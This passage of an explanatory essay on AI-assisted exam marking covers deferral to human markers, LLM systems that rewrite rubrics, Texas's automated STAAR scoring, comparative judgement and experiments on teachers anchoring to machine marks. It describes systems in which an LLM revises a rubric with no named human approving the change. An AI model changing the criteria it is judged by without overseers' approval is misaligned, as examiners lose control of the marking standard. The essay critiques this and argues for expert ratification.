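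Item response theory is also weak at finding faults in the rubric. Kortemeyer and Nöhl had accidentally introduced copying errors into two rubric items, and the statistics didn't reveal them. The theory estimates difficulty from the machine's own marks, so if the machine gives almost no one credit because the rubric is faulty, the item looks hard and each lost mark looks normal.

The method can catch real cases of unfamiliar working, though. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, applied it to 342 exams marked by GPT-5. One strong student made an early sign error and then worked correctly from the wrong result. The teaching assistant credited the later steps and gave two points, while GPT-5 did not credit them and gave one. Because the low marks were unusual for that student, the system would have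 sent the work to a person.

GPT-5 could make 81% of the marking decisions in that exam with an R² of 0.89, or about 30% with an R² of 0.95. Kortemeyer and colleagues considered only the second option good enough for high-stakes use, and it leaves about 70% of the decisions to people.

### Asking the model what a person should check

For the 2026 study, Kortemeyer marked the thermodynamics exam again using GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released this year. The model received each student's complete handwritten exam, whereas the earlier systems had worked from transcriptions. It also received the questions, worked solutions and rubric, and marked each exam once against 95 criteria. Kortemeyer prompted it to accept equivalent derivations and to credit correct work that followed from an earlier mistake.

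The system also had to recommend parts for human review. The reasons included illegible writing, conflicting final answers, missing pages and ambiguities in applying the rubric that could affect the mark.

| How the system chose what to keep | Share of marking kept | R² on that share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement over ten runs (study published in 2024) | 84% | 0.49 |
| Item response theory, GPT-4-Turbo | 80% | 0.72 |
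| Item response theory, with people checking every refusal | 50% | 0.91 |
| GPT-6 Astra's own recommendations | 63% | 0.98 |

All four rows concern the same exam, but they don't allow a fair comparison of sources of confidence, because the models improved enormously and the studies counted and excluded work differently. Before any deferral, GPT-6 Astra's totals already had an R² of 0.94 with the human totals, which is higher than GPT-4-Turbo's R² on the half of the items that weren't deferred. The revised rubric and the model's access to the original diagrams may explain part of that difference.

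The 63% is a share of rubric decisions, not of time, and the share varied by problem. GPT-6 Astra kept only 46% on the aircraft engine problem, which included a diagram, compared with 64% to 72% on the others.

Of all these methods, this comes closest to what a Scottish marker does when an answer falls outside the marking instructions. The model can flag the rubric itself as ambiguous, which a probability or a vote cannot do. But Kortemeyer calls its criteria for flagging opaque, and there is no setting to make it more cautious. The study also doesn't show what share of the unexpected answers it flagged. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), another physics study, found that some high-confidence marks on olympiad papers differed from the official ones. It recommends using confidence to decide what examiners check first, and having an examiner check marks before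 they become final.

### Doubt about a mark and gaps in a rubric

A scorer can be unsure of a mark when the rubric is perfectly clear, and sure of a mark when the rubric has nothing to say. Deferral based on repeated marking separates the rows of this table, whereas an exam board concerned about unanticipated answers needs to separate the columns:

| | The rubric settles the mark | The rubric does not settle the mark |
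|---|---|---|
| **The runs agree** | A candidate states the formula and gets 5050 | Pairing, if all 20 runs give it one mark or all 20 give it three |
| **The runs disagree** | A smudged final digit that could be a 0 or a 6 | "Mindset" for "psychological effects", if some runs accept it and others don't |

The system sends the smudged digit to a person, who can do little except look at it more closely. It marks the pairing answer itself, and whether or not that mark is right, the principal examiner still doesn't learn about the gap in the rubric.

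Marking an answer repeatedly doesn't expose a misreading that affects every mark. In the thermodynamics study published in 2024, the system transcribed each exam once and then marked the transcription ten times. When the transcription was wrong, the ten marks could agree closely because they were all based on the same mistake. Kortemeyer concluded that repeatability was not enough to show that a mark was correct.

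A rubric's wording can have the same effect. In earlier work on the Amsterdam course, one rubric had a point deducted if the student "doesn't explicitly mention division by zero". GPT-4o frequently deducted it from students who had written that you cannot divide by 0. Korthals and colleagues changed the criterion to whether the student had "somehow" explained or mentioned this. Wrong marks on that question fell from 45% to 14%, although the models had changed too. A scorer that reads "explicitly" in this way would probably give the same mark on every run, so the rubric needed rewording and more runs would not have helped.

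An exam board could look for gaps directly by having the scorer use both a fixed rubric and a flexible one, as Yu and colleagues do, but sending an answer to a person whenever the two marks differ instead of awarding the higher one. Both the pairing answer and the glacier sentence would then probably go to a marker. The marks would differ because the rubric's wording differs from its purpose, not because of chance variation between runs.

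This would still miss cases where both readings lead to the same wrong mark. If a rubric allows only beech and the model hasn't learned that elm is also used for toys, it will mark elm wrong under either reading.

A board can also check the answers the software marked with high confidence. In the second column of the table of 24 errors, 18 of the 800 marks the software kept were wrong marks for unexpected answers. A random sample of 100 of those 800 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 18. Checking the sample adds a modest amount of work, and finding one such answer can lead to a ruling that covers the rest. However, the reviewer has to notice that the software's mark is wrong, which people are not always good at.

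### Texas puts deferral into state tests

The largest public argument about software deferring to human markers has been in Texas. In 2023 the state redesigned its STAAR school tests to include many more written answers. That December the Texas Education Agency began using software to mark them, and expanded the system the following spring.

In April 2024, the Texas Tribune described how the state's automated marking system worked. The software learned from about 3,000 answers that people had marked twice. It then marked every written answer, and people marked about a quarter of them again. Those included answers on which the software had low confidence and answers of a kind it didn't recognise, such as ones with a lot of slang or in a language other than English. The state education agency expected to need fewer than 2,000 human scorers, down from about 6,000 the year before, and to save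 $15 million to $20 million a year.

Texas has separate triggers for uncertain scores and for unfamiliar answers, which most of the research systems lack. But slang and Spanish are unfamiliar in their wording. An answer in standard English that defended an unanticipated reading of the passage might set off neither trigger.

The dispute began after the December 2023 tests, when The Dallas Morning News reported that about eight in ten written answers in English II, a high-school course, had scored zero, compared with about a quarter that spring. District leaders suspected the software. The agency replied that the groups were different, since many of those who sit the test in the autumn are retaking it. That objection is reasonable, and the two percentages alone can't show whether the software was at fault. People could settle the question by marking a random sample of the answers that scored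 zero, without seeing the machine's mark.

Districts could pay for re-marking at $50 a test, a fee the state waived if the score went up. Dallas reportedly submitted about 4,600 tests from spring 2024, and about 2,000 (43%) came back with higher scores. The software's error rate can't be inferred from that figure, because Dallas chose which tests to challenge, people had marked some of them the first time, and two competent markers can give the same essay different marks. But all these tests already had final scores, and roughly 2,000 pupils got better ones because their district had the staff to look for suspicious results and was willing to risk the fees. A pupil with a similar answer in a district that doesn't request re-marking keeps the original score.

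STAAR was still in use in 2026. Under a law that Texas passed in 2025, three shorter tests a year will replace it from the 2027–28 school year.

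## Should a system be allowed to change the rubric?

A system can usefully propose changes to a rubric, but in high-stakes marking a named expert should approve each one, and examiners should apply the new wording to scripts they have already marked. Researchers have built systems that revise rubrics in other ways, including one with no approval step.

### People revise their criteria too

Examiners in Scotland finalise a rubric only after reading real scripts, and people who judge other kinds of work also change their minds once they see it. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, asked nine people who build software with LLMs to write checks on a model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe each name in a sentence. As the participants graded the results, five wanted to add criteria for kinds of bad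 output they had not foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then relaxed this to "most" after seeing how often the model broke the rule.

Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". They say people need criteria before they can grade, but have to grade before they know what their criteria are. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

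These participants invented criteria for an unfamiliar task in 40 minutes or less, while examiners have a syllabus and years of past papers, so examiners' criteria may well drift less. But the finding supports the idea that a rubric written before anyone has seen an answer will need revising.

Revising a rubric doesn't always improve it. The two participants who relaxed their rule may have realised that it was too strict, or they may just have got used to what the model produced. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this doubt about criteria drift in general, and adds that LLMs also shape their criteria around the outputs they are evaluating. Examiners run the same risk. Adding elm to the list of hardwoods for toys corrects a factual mistake in the rubric, whatever candidates wrote. But if examiners stopped looking for rocks scraping the ground in the glacier question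 because few candidates mentioned it, the rubric would be a worse measure of what the question is meant to test, although it would match the answers more closely.

One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Markers face the same choice between consistency and their own judgement whenever they notice a problem halfway through a pile. Software can remove that choice by updating the earlier marks.

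### Rubrics that update marked scripts

On Gradescope, a marking platform owned by the education company Turnitin, a marker can start with a blank rubric and write it while marking, as Gradescope's *Grading submissions with rubrics* explains. Each rubric item has a description and a number of points, and the marker selects the items that apply to an answer. If somebody later edits an item, the change applies to every answer for which a marker selected it, according to the University of Leeds' *Gradescope Marking* guide.

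Suppose markers have finished 400 scripts that include a question asking for the sum from 1 to 100. Gradescope items deduct points from the maximum by default, so the markers wrote a "no formula" item that subtracts two marks and applied it to 60 scripts. Eight of those used pairing, and the other 52 gave 5050 with no valid method. When someone points out that pairing is sound, the principal examiner could change the deduction to zero. That would instantly correct the eight pairing scripts, but it would also give each of the other 52 two marks they didn't earn.

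If the markers had used separate items for "pairing, no formula" and "no valid method", editing the pairing item would have corrected exactly the right scripts. A retroactive update can only distinguish between scripts that markers recorded differently. A single item covering both cases still helps, because Gradescope can list the scripts it applies to, and somebody can reread 60 scripts instead of 400.

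Until 2025, everyone marking a course on Gradescope could edit the rubric. Turnitin's *What's new in Gradescope* acknowledges that this could cause inconsistencies if other markers didn't know about a change. Chapman University's *New Gradescope Feature* (2025) announced a lock that April. An instructor can now restrict editing to instructors or stop it altogether, but all staff can still edit by default. The London School of Economics argues in its guidance that locking makes markers design, test and commit to a rubric before they start.

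Other products restrict changes more tightly. According to Oxford Brookes University's *How do I edit an existing Turnitin rubric or grading form?*, markers can't edit a rubric in Turnitin's own marking tool once they have attached it to an assignment, though they can edit a copy. CoGrader, an AI marking tool, locks the rubric when a teacher approves a submission. That protects approved marks from accidental changes, but it also makes it harder to correct a fault the teacher finds in the rubric while marking the second script.

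### How software revises a rubric

In all these products a person writes the change. Xie, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Grade Like a Human*, hand that job to an LLM. Their system starts with a rubric that people have written, then repeats three steps:

1. The software selects a small sample of students' answers.
2. People mark the sample and give reasons for their marks.
3. The LLM receives the question, the current rubric and the marked sample, and writes a new rubric.

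The researchers tried random samples and samples that matched the spread of marks across all the answers. For the second kind, the LLM first marks every answer with the current rubric, then the software divides the answers into bands by mark and takes at least one from each non-empty band. The sample is then likely to include an answer with a rare mark, but this method doesn't help include an answer with a rare method and a common mark. A random sample of 20 from the 400 scripts would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of the eight that used pairing.

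Xie and colleagues tested the system on six questions from an operating systems course at City University of Hong Kong. Three teaching assistants had marked 40 students' answers to each question. On all six questions, the LLM's marks were closer to the assistants' when it used its own rubric (with matched samples) than when it used the detailed rubric the assistants had used. The average error fell from 9.62 marks to 6.03 on one question, but only from 2.40 to 2.35 on another.

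On five of six simpler questions from an older computer science dataset, the LLM marked less accurately with a rubric it had written than with just a standard answer. The researchers suggest that the model's existing knowledge was enough to judge these answers and that the extra detail made its marking worse.

People influence the rubric through the marks and reasons they give, but nobody approves its wording. Whatever the LLM writes in the last round becomes the rubric.

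*LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) describes GradeHITL, a system that involves an expert more directly. It marks some answers that people have already marked, and an LLM writes questions about anything unclear in the rubric. The system ranks the questions, putting those from its least confident marks first, and sends the top ones to the expert. Another LLM answers the rest. The system then tests each question and reply by adding them to the prompt and checking whether the resulting marks match the human ones. It keeps only the pairs that help.

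Next, an LLM studies the answers it marked wrongly, along with some of the saved replies, and works out what the rubric lacks. It writes "adaption rules" and appends them to the rubric. It never changes the experts' wording, because the researchers feared that changing it could distort the intended scoring. The system produces several versions of the rubric and keeps those that lead to the best agreement with human marks.

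Li and colleagues used 1,376 answers to six questions about how to teach mathematics. Two experts had marked each answer on a three-point scale, and a third settled disagreements. GradeHITL revised the rubrics using 80% of the answers, and the researchers tested the revised rubrics on the rest. With the original rubric, GPT-4o matched the human mark on 62% of answers on average. An earlier system that revised rubrics without consulting anyone reached about 80%, and GradeHITL reached 82%.

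Most of the gain therefore came from revising the rubric against marked answers, and only a little from the expert's replies. GradeHITL was 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than the earlier system on every question, but each test set had only about 46 answers, so a gain of 2 points is roughly one more answer marked correctly.

The way GradeHITL tests replies is a more serious problem for unanticipated answers. Suppose the human markers read the rubric literally and gave the pairing answers one mark each. The LLM generates a question about whether pairing is a valid method, and the expert replies that it is. With that reply in its prompt, the LLM gives pairing answers three marks. The test uses the markers' marks as the standard, so the mismatch counts against the reply, and the system may discard the expert's correction. GradeHITL also gives priority to questions about marks given with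 low confidence, so it might never have generated the question if the LLM had marked the pairing answers with high confidence.

### When machine-written criteria go wrong

Neither system lets an expert veto the new text, so both depend heavily on how well LLMs write criteria. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had Qwen3-14B, a small open model, write rubrics for answers to health questions and compared them with doctors' rubrics. About 56% of the doctors' criteria had no close counterpart in the model's rubric, and about 56% of the model's criteria had none in the doctors'. When the researchers gave the model doctors' rubrics for similar questions, both figures fell to just over 40%. However, the model then repeated itself more. For example, it rewarded an answer that recommended an urgent transfer and separately penalised one that didn't, so a candidate's mark would count the same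 thing twice.

The mistakes had a large effect on scores. Answers written by doctors earned an average of 37% of the available points under the doctors' rubrics, but slightly below zero under the rubrics the model wrote without examples. One of those rubrics may show part of the reason. It assigned −5 points to the criterion that an answer "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". The scoring software added up the points for every criterion an answer satisfied, so an answer that avoided such suggestions would lose five points.

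An examiner reading that rubric would probably spot the minus sign at once. Larger models are also less likely to make such a mistake. Criteria that are reasonable for most answers but wrong for a few are harder to catch, and stronger models still write them.

*Rubricon* used the more capable GPT-5.1 to write its rubrics. The finished system omits a step that compared answers with an expert's, because the criteria that step produced tended to require the expert's own choices. For example, if the expert had used the formula for the sum from 1 to 100, the LLM might have added the criterion "states n(n+1)/2".

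*Rubricon*'s software removes some bad criteria. It collects answers from a stronger and a weaker AI model and drops any criterion that the weaker one meets clearly more often. The equivalent in an exam would be to drop any criterion that weak candidates meet more often than strong ones. That would be unlikely to remove "states n(n+1)/2", because most strong candidates probably do state it, and the few who use pairing instead would barely affect the average.

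After two rounds of additions and removals, the rankings from *Rubricon*'s rubrics had an average correlation of 0.43 with those from experts' rubrics, up from 0.36 for the first draft. *Rubricon* recommends that experts always review the results. The findings from both projects are a reason to have somebody read any change an LLM proposes to an exam rubric. They don't show how often a single proposed change would be wrong, because both projects created rubrics from scratch, mainly for judging AI models' answers.

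### Fixed, extended and ratified rubrics

An exam board could keep the rubric's text fixed, let the system extend it according to its purpose, or let the system propose changes for an expert to ratify. Suppose the board notices the gap after 400 scripts, eight of which used pairing and got one mark each. Thousands of scripts are still waiting. The table shows what pairing candidates would get under each policy:

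| Policy | Among the 400 scripts already marked | Among later scripts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the text fixed | 1 | 1 | The principal examiner, before marking |
| System extends the text from now on | 1 | 3 | The software |
| System extends the text and re-marks | 3 | 3 | The software |
| Expert ratifies a change from now on | 1 | 3 | The principal examiner |
| Expert ratifies a change and markers re-mark | 3 | 3 | The principal examiner |

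A fixed rubric has advantages. A candidate's mark doesn't depend on when the script is marked, and examiners can't lower the standard to suit the answers that come in. But candidates who face the same rule can still get different marks for the same understanding, as the pairing candidates do.

Better drafting, such as offering a mark for any valid method, reduces this conflict but can't always prevent it, because some rubrics contain mistakes. If a rubric accepts only beech when elm is also correct, somebody has to either change the rubric or knowingly mark right answers wrong.

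*SoK* describes two duties of examiners under German examination law. They must apply their standards equally to every script, and they must not mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong. The second duty rules out keeping a faulty rubric, and the first rules out correcting it only for later scripts.

Letting the system extend the rubric is faster. A current LLM would very likely recognise pairing, and if the board reran it on the first 400 scripts, every candidate who used pairing could get three marks within minutes. Human markers also extend rubrics whenever they decide two answers are equivalent, so forbidding software to do the same may seem odd.

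Software extending a rubric differs from a marker doing so partly in scale, because a software mistake can affect everyone's scripts, not only those one marker reads. Some extensions also require deciding what the exam is for, such as whether the first method mark rewards any sound method or only a general one. An LLM would have to make that decision, and if it extended the rubric without telling anyone, the principal examiner wouldn't know it had done so.

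*SoK* also found no automated scorer that researchers had tested on defensible alternative solutions to law questions, yet a board that let a scorer extend the rubric would rely on it to handle such answers well. The risk of a poor extension may be acceptable in a homework quiz, because the teacher can correct a bad mark the next day, but it is much harder to justify when a university place depends on the result.

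Ratification takes more of an expert's time, but one ruling can settle many answers. If 2% of 50,000 candidates use pairing, a single decision covers about 1,000 of them. The table also shows that an expert's approval isn't enough on its own. Without re-marking, the first eight candidates get the same result whether or not the change was ratified.

### What a ratified change needs

A good proposal would include real borderline answers and show which marks would change, because an expert can't judge a proposal from its wording alone. "Accept pairing", for example, doesn't specify whether 50 × 101 earns both method marks without an explanation, or what to give a candidate who pairs correctly but counts 49 pairs.

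*ValiAssist* (2026) describes a tool that does something similar for AI feedback on students' programs. Instructors in an early study hesitated to apply a criterion widely because they couldn't tell whether it would work beyond the case in front of them. The tool therefore shows where each part of a criterion matches the feedback, and the instructor can refine the criterion by adding examples. The instructor gives final approval before students receive anything. A marking system could similarly show the principal examiner the 60 scripts without a formula, with the eight that would gain marks at the top.

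Any change to the rubric needs a named approver. In GradeHITL, the expert's replies, another LLM's replies and an agreement score all shape the final rubric, so nobody could say who had decided to give credit for pairing. If the principal examiner signs the change, markers know whose ruling to follow and a candidate's school knows who can explain it.

The board also needs a record of each version of the rubric. For the sum, an entry might read: "Version 2. First method mark: the formula or another valid general method, such as pairing. Reason: pairing proves the total." The entry should include the old wording, the date, the approver and the scripts that prompted the change. Each mark should be stored with the number of the version used to award it. Otherwise, if a script that used pairing had one mark, the board couldn't tell whether it had been marked wrongly under version 2 or marked under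 version 1 and not yet updated. Some current software keeps much less. The University of Tasmania's learning platform lets instructors make minor changes to a rubric they have already used and labels the new text "Edited", but the label disappears when they save and close the rubric.

When software does the marking, the version of the scoring model matters as much as the version of the rubric. *SoK* proposes a single versioned rubric for each examiner and task, corrections that apply to every script, and a model that stays the same throughout. If the board reran an LLM on whole scripts to credit pairing, other marks might change too, because LLMs don't always give the same answer the same mark. Re-marking only the method marks for this question would avoid that. *SoK* adds that nobody has yet tested how consistently such a system applies a standard across scripts and versions.

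Which scripts need re-marking depends on whether the change loosens or tightens the rubric. A ruling that gives marks for pairing can only affect candidates who lost method marks, so examiners don't need to re-mark the other 340 scripts. If they tightened the glacier rubric to require a mention of rocks scraping the ground, they would have to reread the answers that had earned marks.

Software can search for these answers, but it may miss the ones it misread before. Xie and colleagues had an LLM compare groups of marked answers and look for marks that seemed inconsistent. When they planted wrong marks, its accuracy ranged from 62% to 77% across the six questions. So a person should also read some of the scripts the software leaves unchanged. All this has to happen before examiners set the grade boundaries.

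### Ranking answers without a rubric

Some researchers would avoid the problem by dropping the written criteria. In comparative judgement, a judge looks at two scripts side by side and decides which is better. Different judges compare each script with several others, and a statistical model turns their decisions into a scale. A common version gives every script a quality value and assumes that:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

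Here a and b are the values of scripts A and B. If the values are equal, each script has a 50% chance of winning. If a is one unit higher than b, script A has a 73% chance. The software finds the values that best fit all the decisions.

When judges compare answers with each other instead of marking them against a rubric, an essay with an unforeseen argument is judged on the same terms as any other. This method is a poor fit for a question that asks for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100, because many candidates give equally correct answers and a judge would have to prefer one of them.

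For longer work, one recent study strongly favours paired comparison over rubric scoring. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored responses against rubrics and also compared them in pairs. The rankings from paired comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, against 0.15 for those from rubrics. The comparisons also took less than half the time.

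The gap is much narrower for single decisions, where comparisons favoured the intended winner 67% of the time and rubrics 54%. Much of the method's strength seems to come from combining many decisions. A Cambridge Assessment paper, *The concurrent validity of comparative judgement outcomes compared with marks*, supports this. In 16 of its 20 datasets, individual decisions based on ordinary marks agreed better with other evidence of candidates' ability than individual paired comparisons did. AQA's *Comparative Judgement* reports reliability of 0.73 to 0.99, higher than examiners with a mark scheme usually achieve, but also notes that many examiners judge each piece of work.

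Researchers disagree about how much that reliability matters. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, dispute the idea that the method is inherently valid because it collects experts' views. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, replied with findings from a decade of research. Even if the rankings are valid, the method gives a single expert less authority. A principal examiner can rule that an unusual argument deserves full credit, and every marker has to follow the ruling, but in comparative judgement the same person is one judge among many. If only two judges in ten see that the argument is sound, the essay will probably lose most of its comparisons. Yang and colleagues point out that the combined results are also hard to audit, so the candidate may never find out what went wrong.

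AI judges now make these comparisons too. Christodoulou and Wheadon, who work for the assessment company No More Marking, report that its AI judges agree with human judges on 82% to 83% of comparisons of creative writing, while two humans agree on about 85%. They still include human judgements, because they want pupils to learn to write in ways that other people appreciate.

The company's newest system, which 14 schools piloted in the summer of 2026, uses a rubric again. No More Marking's *Double Marker* explains that AI judges rank all the scripts from a practice GCSE English exam without a mark scheme. Teachers then mark a small sample with the exam board's scheme, without seeing the AI's results, and the software uses their marks to convert the ranking into a scale of marks. If a teacher's mark differs widely from the AI's, the system flags the script, and a senior marker can overrule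 the AI. But an unconventional essay outside the sample has no teacher's mark to compare with the AI's, so this check can't flag it for the senior marker.

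## Do people who check machine marks really make the decision?

People who check machine marks often make only part of the decision. They nearly always have formal authority, because the rules let them overrule the machine. They have effective authority only if they change the wrong marks and leave the right ones alone. In the main experiment on marking, teachers who reviewed an obviously harsh mark corrected about half of the error on average, and slightly less when they believed software had given the mark.

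For any wrong mark the software gives:

chance of correction = chance that a person sees the mark × chance that the person changes it

Exam boards decide how many machine marks people will check, but they rarely know how often those people correct a wrong mark. Suppose software gives one mark out of three to every answer that uses pairing, when each deserves all three, and a person reviews every answer. If reviewers correct the mark half the time, half of those candidates still lose two marks, even though a person has approved every result.

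Counting how often reviewers overrule the software doesn't show how often they catch its mistakes. If they change two marks in 100, the software may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving whatever they see. A board could find out by giving reviewers some scripts with deliberately wrong machine marks, much as SQA slipped pre-marked scripts into its markers' work. The board would need to include answers like pairing, which SQA advised its examiners to leave out.

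Researchers who study deferral mostly skip this problem by assuming or simulating what reviewers do. In practice, seeing the machine's mark first may lead reviewers to give a mark closer to it than they otherwise would, an effect called anchoring.

### An experiment with 1,339 teachers

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested how teachers respond to wrong marks. They preregistered the experiment, putting their plan on public record in advance. They recruited 1,339 teachers across Greece through school email lists, regional school boards and professional forums. The online survey typically took about seven minutes.

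Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise in their own subject, a list showing which of its five answers were right and which were wrong, and a mark of 5 out of 10. For each teacher, the survey randomly attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI system. The researchers had chosen the mark themselves, so the error was the same in both cases.

They also varied the direction of the error. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were right, so the fair mark was 8. In the generous version only one was right, so the fair mark was 2. The teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved, and the researchers calculated:

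gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who kept the 5 had a gap of 3, and one who gave the fair mark had a gap of 0.

| | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Mark too generous | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Goulas and colleagues report that harsh marks left a 22% larger gap when labelled as AI marks than when labelled as a colleague's. That percentage is the adjusted difference, 0.30 marks, divided by the gap under the colleague label. The adjustment allows for teachers' age, experience, subject, location and other characteristics. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%. On either figure, the AI label lowered the pupil's result by less than a third of a mark out of ten.

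The more worrying result is that much of the three-point error survived the teachers' review under both labels. About half of it remained when the mark was too harsh, and about 60% or slightly more when it was too generous, even though the teachers had a list of the right and wrong answers. The researchers say that teachers anchored strongly on the mark they saw. But no group marked these exercises without a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from anchoring. Some of it may have come from teachers' reluctance to give anyone 2 out of 10.

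An average gap of 1.5 could mean that every teacher moved halfway towards the fair mark. It could also mean that half left the 5 alone and half corrected it fully, in which case two pupils with identical work would get marks three points apart.

The experiment also didn't prove that the label makes no difference for generous marks, because the confidence interval for those marks is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when the researchers analysed both versions together, they found a statistically significant difference between the label's effects on harsh and generous marks.

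A scorer that applies the rubric literally marks some candidates too harshly, such as the one who used pairing. If the Greek result applies to exam marking, these candidates lose more when the reviewer knows that a machine gave the mark.

### Why a harsh mark might survive

Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, explains in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that when AI is strict, "people read that as competence", but they don't give it the same benefit of the doubt when it is lenient.

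The evidence for this comes from questions the teachers answered after marking. They rated the ability, responsibility, fairness and good intentions of whoever had supposedly given the 5, and said whether they understood the reasons for the mark. The researchers then estimated how much of the label's effect passed through each rating. For harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These add up to more than 100% because the researchers tested each rating separately and the ratings overlap.

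This explanation is less certain than the main result, and the researchers call the evidence for it suggestive. A teacher who had just agreed with a mark might rate its source highly to justify that choice. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings. They rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions, yet the researchers attribute their acceptance of its harsh marks to its higher perceived ability. In an interview for Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou said that the teachers' distrust "didn't make them more vigilant", and called this contrast between their opinions and their behaviour the most surprising finding.

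The label's effect on harsh marks was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a first degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. But the researchers warn that some estimates overlap, so these groups may not really differ. If humanities teachers do defer more, reviewers may be least independent on essays, where a rubric leaves the most to judgement.

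The experiment was much simpler than real marking. Each teacher marked one exercise, no real pupil's result depended on it, and no teacher had already marked hundreds of scripts. Most importantly, the teachers could work out the fair mark from the list. Someone reviewing the pairing answer has no such list and must understand the method before they can see any error to correct. Goulas and colleagues think that ambiguity, time pressure and tiredness could make people rely on AI more, or could prompt them to think more independently. More reliance seems likelier for hurried markers, but this experiment can't show whether that is true.

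### Reviewers who ignore good advice

Every suggested mark in the Greek experiment was wrong, so ignoring the suggestions could only help teachers. But most marks from a decent automated scorer are right, and a reviewer who changes a correct mark does harm, just as one who accepts a wrong mark does.

The best evidence of this opposite mistake comes from medicine. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions, extra information about the case that the AI didn't have, or both. The extra information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own information, when the two partly rested on the same evidence.

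The second mistake could easily happen in marking. Suppose a marker and a scorer each judge correctly, 80% of the time, whether an unfamiliar method deserves credit, and that half of such methods do. If their mistakes are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right is:

0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) = 94%

If the marker and the machine always make the same mistakes, perhaps because both apply the rubric literally, the chance that a mark they agree on is right is still only 80%. A marker who treats the machine's agreement as an independent opinion will be too confident in the mark.

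Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, it is usually better for either a radiologist or the AI to assess a case alone than for a radiologist to use the AI's help. Marking an essay is a different skill from reading a scan, so the conclusion may not apply to marking. But experts gave a machine's advice too much weight in one experiment and too little in the other, so telling reviewers to be more sceptical won't necessarily help.

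Explanations might help reviewers tell good advice from bad. The Greek team has registered an experiment to test this, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), and aims to recruit about 1,500 teachers. Some would see no suggested mark, some an AI's mark, and some the same mark with a little context and a one-sentence reason. Some of the suggestions would be right and others wrong. The comparison with unassisted teachers would also measure anchoring properly. The registry entry has no results yet. Explanations may not help, because an LLM can write a plausible reason for a wrong mark as easily as for a right one.

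### Ways to combine people and machines

Williamson sets out several ways to keep people involved if AI becomes the main marker. They could mark all or some of the answers a second time, or just monitor the statistics of the marks. AI could also check people's marks. With second marking, it matters a lot whether the person sees the machine's mark first.

The table shows what each design would do with a pairing answer that the software scores at one mark. The savings are relative to one person marking every answer once, and exclude the cost of the software.

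| Design | What happens to the pairing answer | Human marking saved |
|---|---|---|
| People check a random 10% of marks | There is a 10% chance that a person sees it | About 90% |
| A person reviews every mark | A person sees it with the 1 beside it | Depends on how quickly they review |
| A person and the software mark independently | A person marks it without seeing the 1 | None, or half if two people marked before |
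| People mark only flagged answers, say 25% | A person sees it only if the software flags it | About 75% |
| People monitor statistics | Nobody reads it | Nearly all |
| A person marks and the software checks | A person marks it first, and the software may query a 3 | None on the first marking |

Sample checks are better at finding faults in a system than at protecting individual candidates. Suppose 25 candidates out of 50,000 use an unlisted method and the software marks all of them wrongly. If people check a share s of the marks, and change a wrong one with probability c, the chance that they correct at least one of the n wrong marks is:

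1 − (1 − sc)ⁿ

Suppose an automated marker makes the same mistake on 25 candidates' answers, and reviewers check a random 10% of all answers. If the reviewers correct every wrong mark they see, the chance that they correct at least one of the 25 is about 93%. If they correct only half of the wrong marks they see, the chance falls to 72%, and if they correct one in five, it falls to 40%. A correction helps only one candidate unless the reviewer reports the mistake and the board finds the other candidates affected.

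If a person reviews every mark, every candidate gets a human reading, but seeing the software's mark first can anchor all of those readings. Independent marking removes the anchor because the marker doesn't see the software's mark. It also produces useful disagreements. If the marker gives the pairing answer three marks and the software gives it one, a senior examiner can then look at it. This doesn't work if the marker also reads the rubric literally, since both will give one mark and nobody will look again.

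New Jersey has moved away from independent marking in its state tests. According to GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*, the state began around 2016 to have one person and one machine score each piece of writing, with a second person reading it if the scores were far apart. By 2025, software alone scored about 90% of the essays. For the new tests in spring 2026, the contractor Cambium expected to send 25% of responses to people, including any that the software flagged as "unusual" or "borderline". People would mark more than they did the year before, but software alone would still mark most pupils' writing. Whether a person reads an unanticipated answer depends on the flagging.

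Having software check human marks is the least ambitious design, but it could catch a confident marker who gives the pairing answer one mark without asking anybody. If the software gave that answer three marks, it could flag the answer to a team leader. The first marker would not have been influenced by the software's mark, but whoever resolved the disagreement would see both marks unless the board hid them.

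### The cost of a proper review

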